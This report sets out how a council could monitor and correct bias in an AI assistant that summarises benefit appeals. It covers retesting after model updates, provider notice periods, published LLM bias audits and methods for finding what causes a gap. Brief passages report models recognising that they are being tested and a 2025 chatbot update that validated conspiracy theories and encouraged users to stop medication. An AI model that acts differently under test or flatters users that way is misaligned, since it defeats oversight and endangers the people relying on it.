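Computer scientists monitor aircraft and distributed networks in another way. An engineer writes down a property the system must always satisfy, and a program checks it while the system runs. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this for fairness. The user can write, in a single line, that two groups' approval rates must not differ by more than a chosen limit. The tool updates the rates as decisions arrive and warns the user as soon as the difference exceeds the limit.

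The team applied FairMon to a public EU database in which large online platforms report their moderation decisions. In December 2025, the Google Play Store consistently automated more than 90% of its decisions on content in Italian and English. For German, the share often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends, a pattern that a weekly average would not have shown.

In the German example, a warning that appears on Monday and disappears on Saturday may reflect staff working hours rather than a change in the software. FairMon can pull estimates based on few cases towards an expected value, which prevents some false warnings, but its basic rule has no set false alarm rate. The council could use FairMon to specify precisely what to monitor, but would still need one of the statistical methods to decide when a difference is more than chance.

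*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that provides error bounds and updates them after every event. It can track a gap between groups that changes because of the system's own decisions. In the paper's main example, a bank lends to people in two groups, and each repayment or default changes the borrower's credit score. The monitor requires, as an input, how much each event changes the group's average. That requirement is reasonable for credit scores, which might rise by one point after a repayment. But nobody knows beforehand how much a model update will change the share of bad summaries, so the method does not work for the council's problem.

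### What goes wrong with generative systems

A cumulative sum monitor compares each week's gap with a baseline, which a model update can make irrelevant. The council could measure a new baseline after each update, but that takes eight weeks of letters, by which time the next update is due, and the estimate is still rough. If it is too low by one standard error, or about 1.3 points, the monitor in the earlier example will give a false alarm about every 47 weeks instead of every 338. If it is too high by the same amount, the monitor will take about nine weeks to detect a 5-point gap instead of six.

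A new baseline can also make a bad gap look normal. If each version is 2 points worse than the last and the council resets the baseline every time, the gap could reach 10 points after five updates without any single change being large enough to detect.

Comparing every version with the same fixed standard is better, such as a gap of zero or the largest gap the council will tolerate. The council then has to decide whether to restart the sum at each update. If it restarts the sum, the monitor will often miss a 3-point gap, which takes about 12 weeks to detect. Otherwise, evidence from an old version can trigger an alarm after a new one has fixed the problem. To protect residents, the council should keep the sum running, since the gap affects them whichever version caused it. A separate test at each update can then show whether the new version is responsible.

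**Related cases.** The formulas treat every letter as independent, but an advice charity may write appeals for many residents from one template. If the assistant misreads the template, it will get most of those summaries wrong. When each adviser writes m letters and the results for one adviser's letters have a correlation of ρ, n letters contain only as much information as this number of independent ones:

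n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If 25 advisers write five letters each and the correlation between letters by the same adviser is 0.3, the 125 letters provide about as much information as 57 independent ones. If the same is true of the other group and the council ignores this correlation, the time between false alarms falls from 338 weeks to about 44. A template that stays in use for months also makes one week's gap correlate with the next. In an example from Bourazas, a correlation of 0.5 between successive values cuts the average time between false alarms from 200 periods to 38.

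The council can reduce the problem by averaging the results for each adviser, as with repeated comparisons of one request in the name test, but testing repeatedly as results come in can still produce too many false positives. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which each person gives several answers and the questions have no real effect. The ordinary test allowed for related answers from the same person, but checking it after every ten people still produced far too many false positives. A version designed for continuous checking kept the false positive rate below 5%. The council therefore needs to average the results for each adviser and also use a test designed for repeated checking.

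The same problem arises when much of a use comes from one employee. If one officer pastes in most of the second-language appeals and adds the instruction "keep it very short", the gap may come from that instruction. More letters from the same officer would make the estimate of the gap more precise but wouldn't show whether the instruction caused it.

**New uses.** When staff start using the assistant for something new, there are no earlier results to serve as a baseline, but some methods can detect a change without one. The survey *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes a method that repeatedly estimates the average from older and from more recent data, and raises an alarm when the two estimates are incompatible. Like any monitor that looks only for changes, it would miss a gap present from the start.

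For a new use, the council should therefore test whether a gap exists before testing whether it has changed. Testing by betting suits this because it can start with the first pair of letters and needs no baseline. It will still be slow with small numbers. The 60 housing notices a week would give at most 30 pairs, so detecting a 5-point gap between two languages would take about 19 weeks at the pace of the earlier example. This is another reason for the council to have a human translator check those notices instead of waiting for a statistical result.

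## Testing again when the model changes

The council's weekly monitor needs about six weeks to detect a 5-point gap, and the supplier updates the model about every eight weeks. Testing each new version would reveal a problem much sooner. But the council has to know when there is a new version, and providers sometimes release one under the same model name.

### What can change

Several parts of a system shape each answer, and a change to any of them can open or close a gap.

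| What changes | How a gap could open in the appeal summaries | Can the council see the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | The new model pays less attention to the end of a letter | Only if the provider announces it or changes the version name |
| System prompt (standing instructions added to each request) | A new instruction to be brief cuts points that come late | Yes if the council wrote the prompt, usually not otherwise |
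| Safety filter | The filter blocks letters that describe violence, which some groups send more often | It sees blocked answers but not the new rule |
| Retrieval (the search that finds documents for the model) | The new search copes worse with unusual spelling | Only for documents it manages itself |
| Routing (the choice of which model gets a request) | Short letters go to a cheaper model | Only if the response names the model |
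| Default settings, such as how long the model reasons | Less reasoning means more mistakes on unclear letters | Yes if it sets them itself |
| Servers and the software that runs the model | Small numerical differences alter some answers | No |
| Replacement of the whole model | Any of the above | Usually, because a retirement has a date |

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) gives documented examples of how models change after release. Google announced on 8 October 2026 that requests for gemini-3.7-flash now go to gemini-3.8-flash. The old name still works, so a customer who never read the changelog could easily miss the switch. Anthropic returned its model Fable 5 to service on 1 July 2026 with the same weights but a new safety filter. OpenAI warns in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter the output of an otherwise unchanged model.

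A pinned version protects against only some of these changes. Four of the providers Facchini examined offer one, but only Anthropic promises without restrictions that the model will stay the same. Even that promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings.

People who use a finished product often know less about which version they are using than those who call a model directly. In August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT but left the July version in its coding tool, Codex, so the two products ran different models under the same name.

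### The same model name, a year apart

To test how long a bias result stays valid, Facchini asked language models to act as venture capitalists. Each model read a short pitch for a start-up, decided whether to invest and, if so, named an amount in euros. The first two rounds used a single pitch, for a language-learning tool, and varied only the founder's name, pronouns and university. The 36 names were of women and men from six groups: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma. The universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, plus a less prestigious one in each of the same countries: Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology.

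Facchini ran each of the 216 combinations 25 times, which made 5,400 calls for each model and pitch. The tests took place in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, and totaled 248,400 calls.

Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name a year later. It received identical prompts both times. The comparison covered nine effects: one for an elite university, one for the founder's gender, five for origin and two for the university's country. The table shows five of the nine as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation of the amounts.

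| Effect on the amount | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Woman founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university, compared with US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The monetary advantage of an elite university fell from about €17,000 to €13,000, and that of a French name disappeared. A joint test of all nine effects gave a p-value of 0.005, so differences this large would occur in about one in 200 tests if nothing had changed.

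No single effect was significant in the strictest analysis, which corrected for testing nine effects and treated the 36 names, not the 5,400 calls, as the independent observations. This analysis is the right one for judging whether the model now treats French founders in general differently, because only six of the names were French. But someone who reruns a fixed test mainly wants to know whether the model answers the same prompts differently. In the call-level analysis, which is more relevant to that question, the changes for French names and elite universities were both significant after correction.

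Call-level tests can exaggerate the evidence for a change, though, because they ignore variation from one day to the next. As a check on this, the October run shows that the effect of a French name moved by 0.07 in five weeks, compared with 0.30 over the year. The joint test is also less certain than its p-value suggests, because such tests can give too many false positives when there are few names. GPT-4.1's answers probably did change, but it is much less clear which biases changed and by how much.

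An exploratory analysis found that almost all of the decline in the elite advantage came from American universities. Harvard's advantage over Utah fell from about €29,000 to €18,000, while the differences between Oxford and Sussex and between Tsinghua and Harbin barely changed. A test using only British universities would have missed the decline.

Facchini also did not record which model answered in 2025, so the evidence that it was GPT-4.1 is the code that sent the requests. The outputs can't show whether OpenAI changed how it ran the model or substituted another one. After seeing the first two rounds of data, Facchini developed the theory that biases persist while audit results expire. Facchini describes the comparison as a check of consistency, not a confirmation.

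The main effect also concerns elite education, which is not a protected characteristic and which an investor might have reason to reward. GPT-4.1 showed no detectable change for gender, which is protected, so the 2025 result would not have badly misled a regulator interested only in sex discrimination.

### When a new model takes over

Facchini also compared each of the four original models with its provider's later model. An elite university was an advantage in every run of every model, but the size of the advantage changed, and the two ways of measuring it often gave conflicting results.

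| Provider | Elite advantage, old model | Elite advantage, new model | Cohen's d, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 | 0.37 and 0.34 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 | 0.42 and 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 | 0.24 and 0.77 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 | 0.23 and 0.51 |

For OpenAI, the gap in euros nearly doubled while Cohen's d fell slightly. For Mistral, the gap in euros shrank while d more than doubled, because the new model's amounts varied much less and d divides the gap by that variation. An organisation that retests should therefore choose its measure before testing. The gap in euros seems the better measure here, since founders receive euros.

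The pattern of nine effects differed in all four pairs. For the elite advantage, only DeepSeek's change stayed statistically significant after correction for all the comparisons. The OpenAI models were tested on the same day, but the models in the other pairs were tested a year apart, so their differences could partly reflect changes in how a provider ran its models over that year.

The bias also took a different form in DeepSeek's new model. The old model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders and, when it funded them, gave them about €30,000 more. The new model funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. A retest that measured only the amounts given to funded founders would have shown the gap shrinking by about two thirds. The council could make the same mistake if it checked only whether summaries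 state the ground of appeal, since a new version might fix that and start getting dates wrong.

In October 2026, Facchini tested six current models on six pitches, including a bookkeeping tool and a marketplace for children's clothes. The elite advantage was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations, and all three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. But in the other five models, the advantage was 1.6 to 2.7 times as large for some pitches as for others. A gap measured on one kind of request is therefore a poor estimate of the gap on another, so comparisons of old and new models need to use the same requests.

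This persistence helps the council decide what to test. If the old version served second-language writers worse, they are the first group to check in the new one. Facchini suggests auditing a provider's successive models as a class, because the evidence would still apply after a model is replaced. That could establish the usual direction of a bias, but the council also needs to know how many summaries the current version gets wrong.

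### How much notice providers give

Deployers can test a new version before relying on it only if they learn of the change in time. Facchini examined the public documents of the five providers whose models were tested and of Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models.

| Company | Stated notice before retiring a generally available model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
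| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement to check |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Removed DeepSeek-V3.1 in May 2026; length of notice unknown |
| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

In the two cases where promised and actual notice could be compared, the provider gave half the notice it had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, so its three months' notice may not have broken the policy, but OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter period. Two cases are too few to establish how often providers give less notice than they promise.

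The contracts offer less protection than the documentation, which providers can edit at any time. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same or that the provider would announce changes, and all let the provider change or discontinue the service. A single researcher coded these documents with help from a language model, and large customers may have negotiated better terms. A council could try to negotiate too. The most valuable term would be notice of changes to a model that keeps its name, because the published notice periods mostly cover retirements.

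### What theory says about updates

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, study whether an auditor could know that a measured gap remained after an update if the provider described the update precisely enough. They consider models that make yes/no decisions. Their main measure is statistical parity, the size of the difference between groups in how often they receive favourable decisions.

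Many updates leave the size of the gap between two groups' approval rates unchanged. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 50% of women. If an update lowers both rates by 20 points, the gap is still 10 points, though both groups are approved less often. The gap is also 10 points if the new model approves 50% of men and 60% of women, because the measure ignores which group is ahead. An update can therefore reverse which group is disadvantaged without changing the measure, so an auditor should report the direction of the gap as well as its size.

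An earlier, stricter approach required an updated model to give the same answers as the old one on a set of audit cases. Ajarra and Basu point out that the set needed is almost large enough to reconstruct the whole model. An owner who had to keep all those answers could hardly change the model.

They instead assume that the owner tells the auditor which models it might switch to. The auditor estimates the old model's gap from a sample of its decisions. In weak auditing, the auditor has to find one permitted model with the same gap, or as close to it as the set allows. In strong auditing, the auditor has to identify exactly which permitted models preserve the gap. Strong auditing would be more useful to a provider, which could then choose any of those models without changing the gap.

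The number of cases an auditor needs depends on the accuracy required and on how varied the permitted models are. For infinite sets of models, Ajarra and Basu measure that variety with a quantity they call the SP dimension. For a finite set, a standard textbook bound gives a sense of the numbers. To estimate the gap of each of K candidate models to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ that all the estimates are that accurate, it is enough to have this many cases from each group:

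n = (2/ε²) × ln(4K/δ)

With ε at 5 percentage points and δ at 5%, an auditor needs about 3,500 cases per group to check one candidate update and about 9,000 to check 1,000 candidates. That is less than three times as many, because the auditor can reuse the same cases for every candidate. These figures are cautious and hold whatever the approval rates are.

The theory's most demanding assumption is that the owner describes the possible updates in advance. The change plans that US medical device makers can agree with the regulator come fairly close to this, but none of the contracts in Facchini's study even requires changes to be announced. Most deployers do not know what the next model could be, so their only practical option is to test the new version when it arrives.

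### What OpenAI retested in 2026

A provider could do part of this work by publishing bias results with every update. OpenAI published such results for some of its 2026 releases. Its April system card for GPT-5.5 includes the name test, according to OpenAI's table of contents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, reports a score of 0.0101 on the test, after the usual division by ten to adjust for difficult requests. That test, like the July test of the GPT-5.6 models, compared only men's and women's names, so it provides no evidence about race.

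In May, OpenAI found no statistically meaningful difference between the new model and two earlier ones because their confidence intervals overlapped. Checking for overlap can miss differences that a direct test would detect. If two estimates are equally precise and independent, a direct test at the usual 5% level detects a difference once they are about 2.8 standard errors apart, but their 95% intervals overlap until they are about 3.9 apart. Comparing the models request by request would probably be even more sensitive, and OpenAI did this elsewhere in the same card to test how often two models produced disallowed content.

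The August update of GPT-5.6 replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. OpenAI reran tests of disallowed content, safety for teenagers, image inputs, conversations about mental health, resistance to manipulation, health advice, factual errors, and dangerous biological and cyber capabilities. OpenAI said it skipped a test on designing viral shells because the result could no longer affect the overall risk rating, and a set of tests of whether the model could speed up AI research because the model was similar to July's.

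OpenAI gave no such explanation for the missing bias result. The July scores cannot replace that result because they are for the older versions, which remained in use in Codex and ChatGPT's Work mode.

Updates have continued since then, including two to GPT-6 Luna in October 2026 alone, according to OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page. A deployer that waits for a published bias score after each update could wait a long time, and the score would still not cover benefit appeals.

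### Keeping records and testing every day

The council should first record which system produced each summary. For every request, it should log the model name it requested, the version named in the response, the date and time, the settings and the system prompt. It also needs to record the test, including the grader and its instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected the health scores for GPT-6 Astra 19 days after publishing them, because it had misconfigured the test. Without a record of the test settings, an error like that could look like a change in the model.

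A version log cannot show every change in a model's behavior. In Facchini's test, the elite advantage in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 between September and October 2026, although the reported version stayed the same. The council should therefore also run a small, fixed set of paired tests every day.

The set could contain 50 invented appeals, each in two versions with the same facts. One version would be fluent, and the other would put the main point late and use some unusual phrases. The assistant would summarise all 100 letters each day, and a pinned grader would check whether each summary includes the ground of appeal. This would add 700 summaries a week to the 5,000 real ones and involve no residents' data. Because the letters never change, a lasting shift in the results must come from the assistant or the grader, and regrading some stored summaries would show which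 one changed.

To interpret a shift, the council first needs to know how much the daily gap varies when nothing has changed. It can measure this by running the set for about 20 days, at different hours, on a version it believes is stable. Facchini repeated the test only once per model and so could not tell whether Claude's shift was a real change or ordinary variation. The variation can be large even within a single run. In one run of GPT-5.6 Sol, the elite advantage was 0.27 in the first half and 0.42 in the second.

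Suppose the daily gap normally varies with a standard deviation of 4 points, and an update widens it by 5 points. A cumulative sum with the same settings as the weekly monitor would detect this in about six days instead of six weeks, and would raise a false alarm about once a year. In six days, the office processes about 170 appeals from second-language writers, compared with 1,200 in six weeks.

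The daily test can detect a change, but it can't measure the gap among real residents, because their letters vary much more than 50 invented ones. The invented letters should also look real, because some models can recognise a test. When OpenAI replayed past coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. It isn't known whether such awareness would affect summaries, but mixing the test letters in with ordinary requests is an easy precaution.

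### Comparing the old and new models on recent letters

Before switching to a new version, the council should run both versions on the same recent letters. Staff already check 125 letters from each group a week, so in just over three weeks they will have 400 letters per group whose ground of appeal is known. If checking a summary against that ground takes a minute, checking both versions' summaries of all 800 letters would take about 27 hours. The checkers should not know which version produced which summary.

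Running the old version again is better than reusing its stored summaries. For its July forecast of rule-breaking, OpenAI had both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last answers in stored conversations, then compared the two sets. The rates of rule-breaking typically differed by a factor of 1.2 between GPT-5.5's rewritten answers and those users had originally received, even though the same model wrote both. OpenAI attributes most of this difference to chance, but differences in the test setup could have a similar effect.

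The council's results might look like this:

| Result | 400 letters by second-language writers | 400 letters by other residents |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right, new version wrong | 30 | 10 |
| Old version wrong, new version right | 14 | 22 |
| Share wrong, old version | 15% | 10% |
| Share wrong, new version | 19% | 7% |

As with the stereotyped pairs in the name test, only the letters on which the two versions disagree count. For second-language writers, the test statistic is:

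z = (30 − 14) / √(30 + 14) ≈ 2.4

This is above the usual threshold of 1.96, so the 4-point increase is unlikely to be due to chance. If the council had tested each version on a different set of 400 letters and found the same error rates, z would have been only about 1.5.

Across 5,000 appeals a week, the new version would reduce the number of bad summaries from 510 to about 374. But bad summaries for second-language writers would rise from 30 to 38, and the gap between their rate of bad summaries and other writers' would grow from 5 percentage points to 12. This version would still pass a test that measured only average quality. Similarly, in the veterans' surgery study, corrections aimed at the average sometimes left gaps open.

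Comparing how often models produce rare failures takes many more test cases. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks to compare serious misbehaviour in two models, and found 34 instances with one and 73 with the other. The council could not replay enough letters to compare models on a failure that affects one letter in a thousand, but a supplier with many similar customers could.

### Limits for each group and a way back

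Before it sees the results, the council should decide what would make it reject a new version. It could accept the version only if it is confident that the error rate has not risen by more than 5 points in any group, meaning that the upper end of a 90% confidence interval for each group's change is below 5 points. For second-language writers, the interval runs from about 1.3 to 6.7 points, so the council would reject the version.

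A limit of 3 points would protect residents better, but the test is not precise enough for it. With 400 letters per group, a new version that was exactly as good as the old one would fail almost half the time. To bring that failure rate below one in ten, the council would need about 1,100 letters from second-language writers, which would take nearly nine weeks to check. By then the supplier would probably have released another version.

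The limit should apply to each group's error rate as well as to the gap. Suppose a different update cut errors from 15% to 13% for second-language writers and from 10% to 4% for everyone else. The gap would grow from 5 points to 9, but both groups would be better off, so the council should accept the update and work on the gap separately. The council also needs a fixed ceiling on each group's error rate, so that small rises don't add up over several updates.

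The council can reject a new version only if the old one is still available. It should ask its supplier to keep the previous version running until the new one has passed, and for some weeks afterwards in case the live monitor finds a problem that the test missed. Test results can differ from results in live use. In August, OpenAI's simulated conversations showed significantly worse responses about self-harm, but a trial with real users found no increase in undesirable responses.

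A gradual release is less helpful for small groups. If the council sent 10% of its appeals to the new version for a week, only about 20 would come from second-language writers. The expected number of bad summaries among them would rise from 3 to 3.8, a change too small to notice.

If the supplier updates everyone at once, the council has no old version to return to. Its fallback is to have officers read the affected letters in full instead of using summaries. It should plan staff time for this, because a backlog would pressure it to accept the new version anyway.

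### Fixed dates or triggers

If a provider updates a model every eight weeks, a yearly audit like the one New York requires for hiring tools is current for at most eight weeks of the year. Facchini therefore argues that changes to the model should trigger new audits. Triggers would include a retirement notice, an announced redirect or a change in the version information returned with each answer.

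Retesting when the model changes is the better rule if the change is visible. It directs testing to the times when a gap is most likely to have changed, and a test before the switch can find a problem before it affects residents. But triggers fail when nobody notices the change, as could have happened with Claude Fable 5.1. They also miss changes outside the model, such as a new kind of letter. And if the deployer decides what counts as a change, it has a reason to overlook small ones, because each retest costs money. A regulator can check much more easily whether an organisation tested by a certain date than whether it retested after every change.

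The council can combine the two by running a full comparison whenever its supplier announces a change, the logged version changes or the daily test raises an alarm. If none of these happens within three months of the last comparison, it runs another anyway. If no new version is available, the full comparison measures each group's current error rate against the fixed ceiling. With an announced update every eight weeks, the comparisons would take about 175 hours of checking a year, and the three-month deadline would not trigger any of them unless the announcements stopped.

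## Finding the cause of a gap and correcting it

When the council's monitor raises an alarm, the gap in its appeal summaries has probably grown. The alarm doesn't show why, and a correction that fixes one cause may not fix another. For example, returning to the previous model won't fix a fault in the log. The investigation may take weeks, so in the meantime officers should read the affected letters in full.

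### The order of investigation

The council should start by checking its own records and its grader, because a fault in either can look like any of the other causes and both take little effort to rule out.

| Possible cause | Test | Correction if the test confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Logging fault | Compare 50 log entries with the original letters, and count missing records in each group | Repair the log and recalculate the gap |
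| 2. Grader change | Rescore old summaries with the current grader | Recalculate the baseline with the current grader |
| 3. Change in who uses the system | Compare error rates on the same kinds of letter before and after the alarm | Improve the handling of the kind that has become common |
| 4. Change in use mix | Calculate the gap separately within each use | Improve or restrict the weak use |
| 5. Model change | Run the old and new versions on the same letters | Return to the old version, or get the supplier to fix the new one |
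| 6. Real difference in treatment | Change only the name or writing style in a letter and compare the summaries | Change the prompt, add human review, retrain the model or stop the use |

Logging faults are easy to miss when they affect one group more than another. For example, if the log keeps only the first page of each letter, a correct summary of a point on page two looks made up. This happens most often with letters from people who put their main point late.

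Several causes can contribute at once. If a grader change explains 2 points of a 6-point rise, the council should correct for those 2 points and keep looking for what caused the other 4.

The last two tests complement each other, since an update may have introduced a difference in treatment. Running both versions on the same letters shows whether the update caused the gap, and changing only the name or style shows whether the system reacts to either one. If neither test finds a cause and a gap remains within a single use, the groups' letters probably differ in content, perhaps because one group has more complicated cases. Telling the assistant to ignore names would not help then.

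### Different letters or different handling

To illustrate the third test, suppose the error rate for second-language writers rises from 10% to 16%. Before the rise, 20% of their letters were longer than two pages, and the assistant got 22% of the long letters and 7% of the short ones wrong. Then an advice charity began helping residents write fuller appeals, and the share of long letters rose to 60%.

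To separate the effect of different letters from the effect of different handling, the council can add up two terms over all kinds of letter:

change in error rate = Σ (new share − old share) × old error rate + Σ new share × (new error rate − old error rate)

If the assistant still gets 22% of long letters and 7% of short ones wrong, the first term is 0.4 × 22% − 0.4 × 7% = 6 points and the second is zero. The whole rise comes from the longer letters, so the council should improve how the assistant handles them.

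In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of split to subgroups. They point out that a change in inputs and a change in handling may affect different people, and that each group may need its own correction. Their method first tests whether either change has made performance much worse for any subgroup above a minimum size. If so, it looks for a few input variables that could explain the drop. They designed it for predictive models with a fixed list of inputs, so the council would first have to describe each letter by features such as length and topic.

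The split also requires old and new letters of the same kind. If the charity's letters are unlike anything the office received before, there is no old error rate to use. To address this, *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) trains a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, then compares old and new handling using cases that the classifier cannot confidently place in either period.

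### When the use mix creates the gap

A gap can also exist when the system works equally well for both groups in every use. Suppose, with new numbers, that the council scores both the letters the assistant drafts and the appeals it summarises. For disabled residents and for everyone else, 95% of the letters and 80% of the appeal summaries are correct. But appeals make up 40% of the assistant's work on disabled residents' cases and only 10% of its work on other residents' cases. The overall scores are:

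other residents: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 93.5%

disabled residents: 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 80% = 89%

The 4.5-point gap is the difference in the share of appeals (0.3) multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the two uses (15 points). *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) notes that economists regularly use a similar calculation, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to study income differences between groups.

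This gap matters even though the assistant summarises other residents' appeals just as badly. Out of every 100 pieces of work for each group, 11 are wrong for disabled residents and 6.5 are wrong for other residents. Eight of the 11 are appeal summaries, compared with two of the 6.5. Disabled residents therefore get four times as many bad summaries in the use where an error can cost someone a payment. Disparate-impact rules are also meant to cover cases like this.

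The council should improve appeal summaries for everyone. Raising their accuracy from 80% to 90% would cut the gap to 1.5 points. Telling the assistant to ignore disability wouldn't help, because it isn't treating disabled residents differently. Returning to an older model would help only if that model summarised appeals better.

The gap can also change over time because the mix of uses changes, even if the model stays the same. If appeals had made up 25% of the work on disabled residents' cases a year earlier, the gap would have been 2.25 points then and would have doubled since.

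Unequal treatment can also be hidden when groups use a system for different mixes of tasks. Suppose the system gets 93% of letters and 75% of summaries right for group A, and 95% and 80% for group B. If summaries make up 10% of group A's cases and 40% of group B's, group A scores 91.2% overall and group B scores 89%. Group A appears better served, although it does worse in both uses.

### Corrections open to a deployer

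**Restricting the use** is the most dependable correction because it works whatever the model does, but staff may not comply. Many public sector workers already use generative AI that their employer has not adopted, so a ban could lead some staff to process appeals through personal accounts. The council should check its logs afterwards and ask staff what they now do with long letters.

Changing a prompt takes little time or money, but the evidence that general anti-bias instructions work is weak. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to decide whether to interview job candidates whose applications were identical except for signs of race and gender. They tried four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

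In a simple version of the task, these instructions brought the differences close to zero. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, location and culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With the same instructions, interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models' written reasons never mentioned race or gender, so an employer reading them would not have noticed.

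*Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that no prompting strategy it tested reduced bias consistently across models. One strategy led Llama 3 70B to rewrite every sentence it received instead of answering the question. *DeFrame* (2026) found that prompts reduced bias, but the improvement did not hold when the framing of the question changed. Its own method was more consistent, but it needs several model calls per question, and most of the tests used small models.

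These studies concern models that react to a person's group. The council's problem is more likely to be missed information, so it could try a more specific instruction. For example, it could tell the assistant to find and quote the sentence in which the resident says why the decision is wrong. This seems more promising than asking the assistant to be fair, but the council would have to test it as it would a model update, on recent letters with the full prompt that staff use.

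Human review can help correct a gap, but how much depends on what the reviewer sees. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared ways of finding job candidates using a gender-fairness score, where higher is fairer. The system's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. Recommendations screened by recruiters scored 0.791, and recruiters' own searches without recommendations scored 0.813. Searches that recruiters made after looking at the recommendations scored highest, so combining the two can be fairer than using either alone.

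There is also evidence that reviewers defer to the system. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites earlier research in which even experienced recruiters who distrusted AI sometimes accepted its feedback by default. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the further difficulty that nobody can judge whether a decision is biased without knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. An officer who sees only a fluent summary cannot know what it left out. The council's second readers avoid this problem because they read the letter without seeing the summary. Review of that kind is expensive, but asking officers to check summaries would probably achieve little.

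**Returning to an older version or changing supplier.** The older version is a good choice if it did better on the same letters and is still available. Changing supplier is slower and may not help, because models from different companies often share a bias. Facchini found this for elite universities, and Karvonen and Marks found hiring biases that went in the same direction in every model. The council should therefore test a new supplier's model on its own letters before signing a contract.

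### Corrections open to a provider

Retraining the model is the only correction on this list that could fix a weakness for all of a provider's customers at once. OpenAI's name test suggests that training can reduce stereotypes. But training aimed at the average case can leave a gap, as some corrections in the veterans' surgery study did.

Karvonen and Marks tested a lighter alternative, which edits the model's internal state while it runs. They first recorded the average internal state for inputs about each of two groups, such as women and men. The difference between these averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u that represents gender inside the model. At each step, the method then moves the internal state v to the midpoint b between the groups along that direction:

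v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) × u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v extends along u. The rest of the state stays the same, so the model loses much of its information about gender but keeps most of the rest.

This edit kept differences in interview rates below 2.5 points in every setting, including those where prompts had failed. It also worked when a candidate's college was the only clue to race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The method needs access to the model's weights, so a council that buys a finished assistant cannot use it. The study covered only two racial groups and two genders, and nobody knows whether a similar edit would help with badly organised letters.

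Filters work better on harm that is recognisable in a single answer, such as a racial slur. A filter would pass a summary that omits the ground of appeal, because the summary looks complete.

Rolling back an update is fast because the provider doesn't have to understand the fault first. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from April 2025, when users complained that an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. A rollback also brings back whatever was wrong with the old version, so unless the harm is urgent, the provider should first compare how the two versions perform for each group.

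### Fairness constraints in eight domains

A common correction for predictive models is to adjust the decisions after the model has produced its scores. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested ThresholdOptimizer, a tool that does this by giving each group its own cutoff. The eight evaluations covered criminal justice, income, law school, consumer credit, agricultural loans, a benchmark collection, healthcare and education.

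The main measure was the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of positive predictions. The tool narrowed this gap in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset where the gap started above 20 points, and in 2 of the 3 where it started between 5 and 20 points. It widened the gap in 3 of the 4 combinations where the gap started below 5 points.

Some of the failures came from the way the study measured or applied the correction:

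| Model and data | Gap before | Gap after | Result of a further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, law school | 32.9 points | 1.1 points | None needed |
| Logistic regression, criminal justice | 54.5 points | 71.4 points | Falls from 38.5 to 18.7 without groups of fewer than 30 people |
| Random forest, education | 23.5 points | 36.3 points | Falls to 0.7 with cutoffs chosen on separate data |
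| Gradient boosting, agricultural loans | 0.9 points | 3.1 points | None reported |

The criminal justice test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and groups that small determined the size of the gap. In the education example, the tool had chosen its cutoffs on the same records the model had learned from, and those cutoffs worked badly on new records. After checks like these, all 14 large gaps narrowed. But the 14 are not fully independent, because five use the same law school data.

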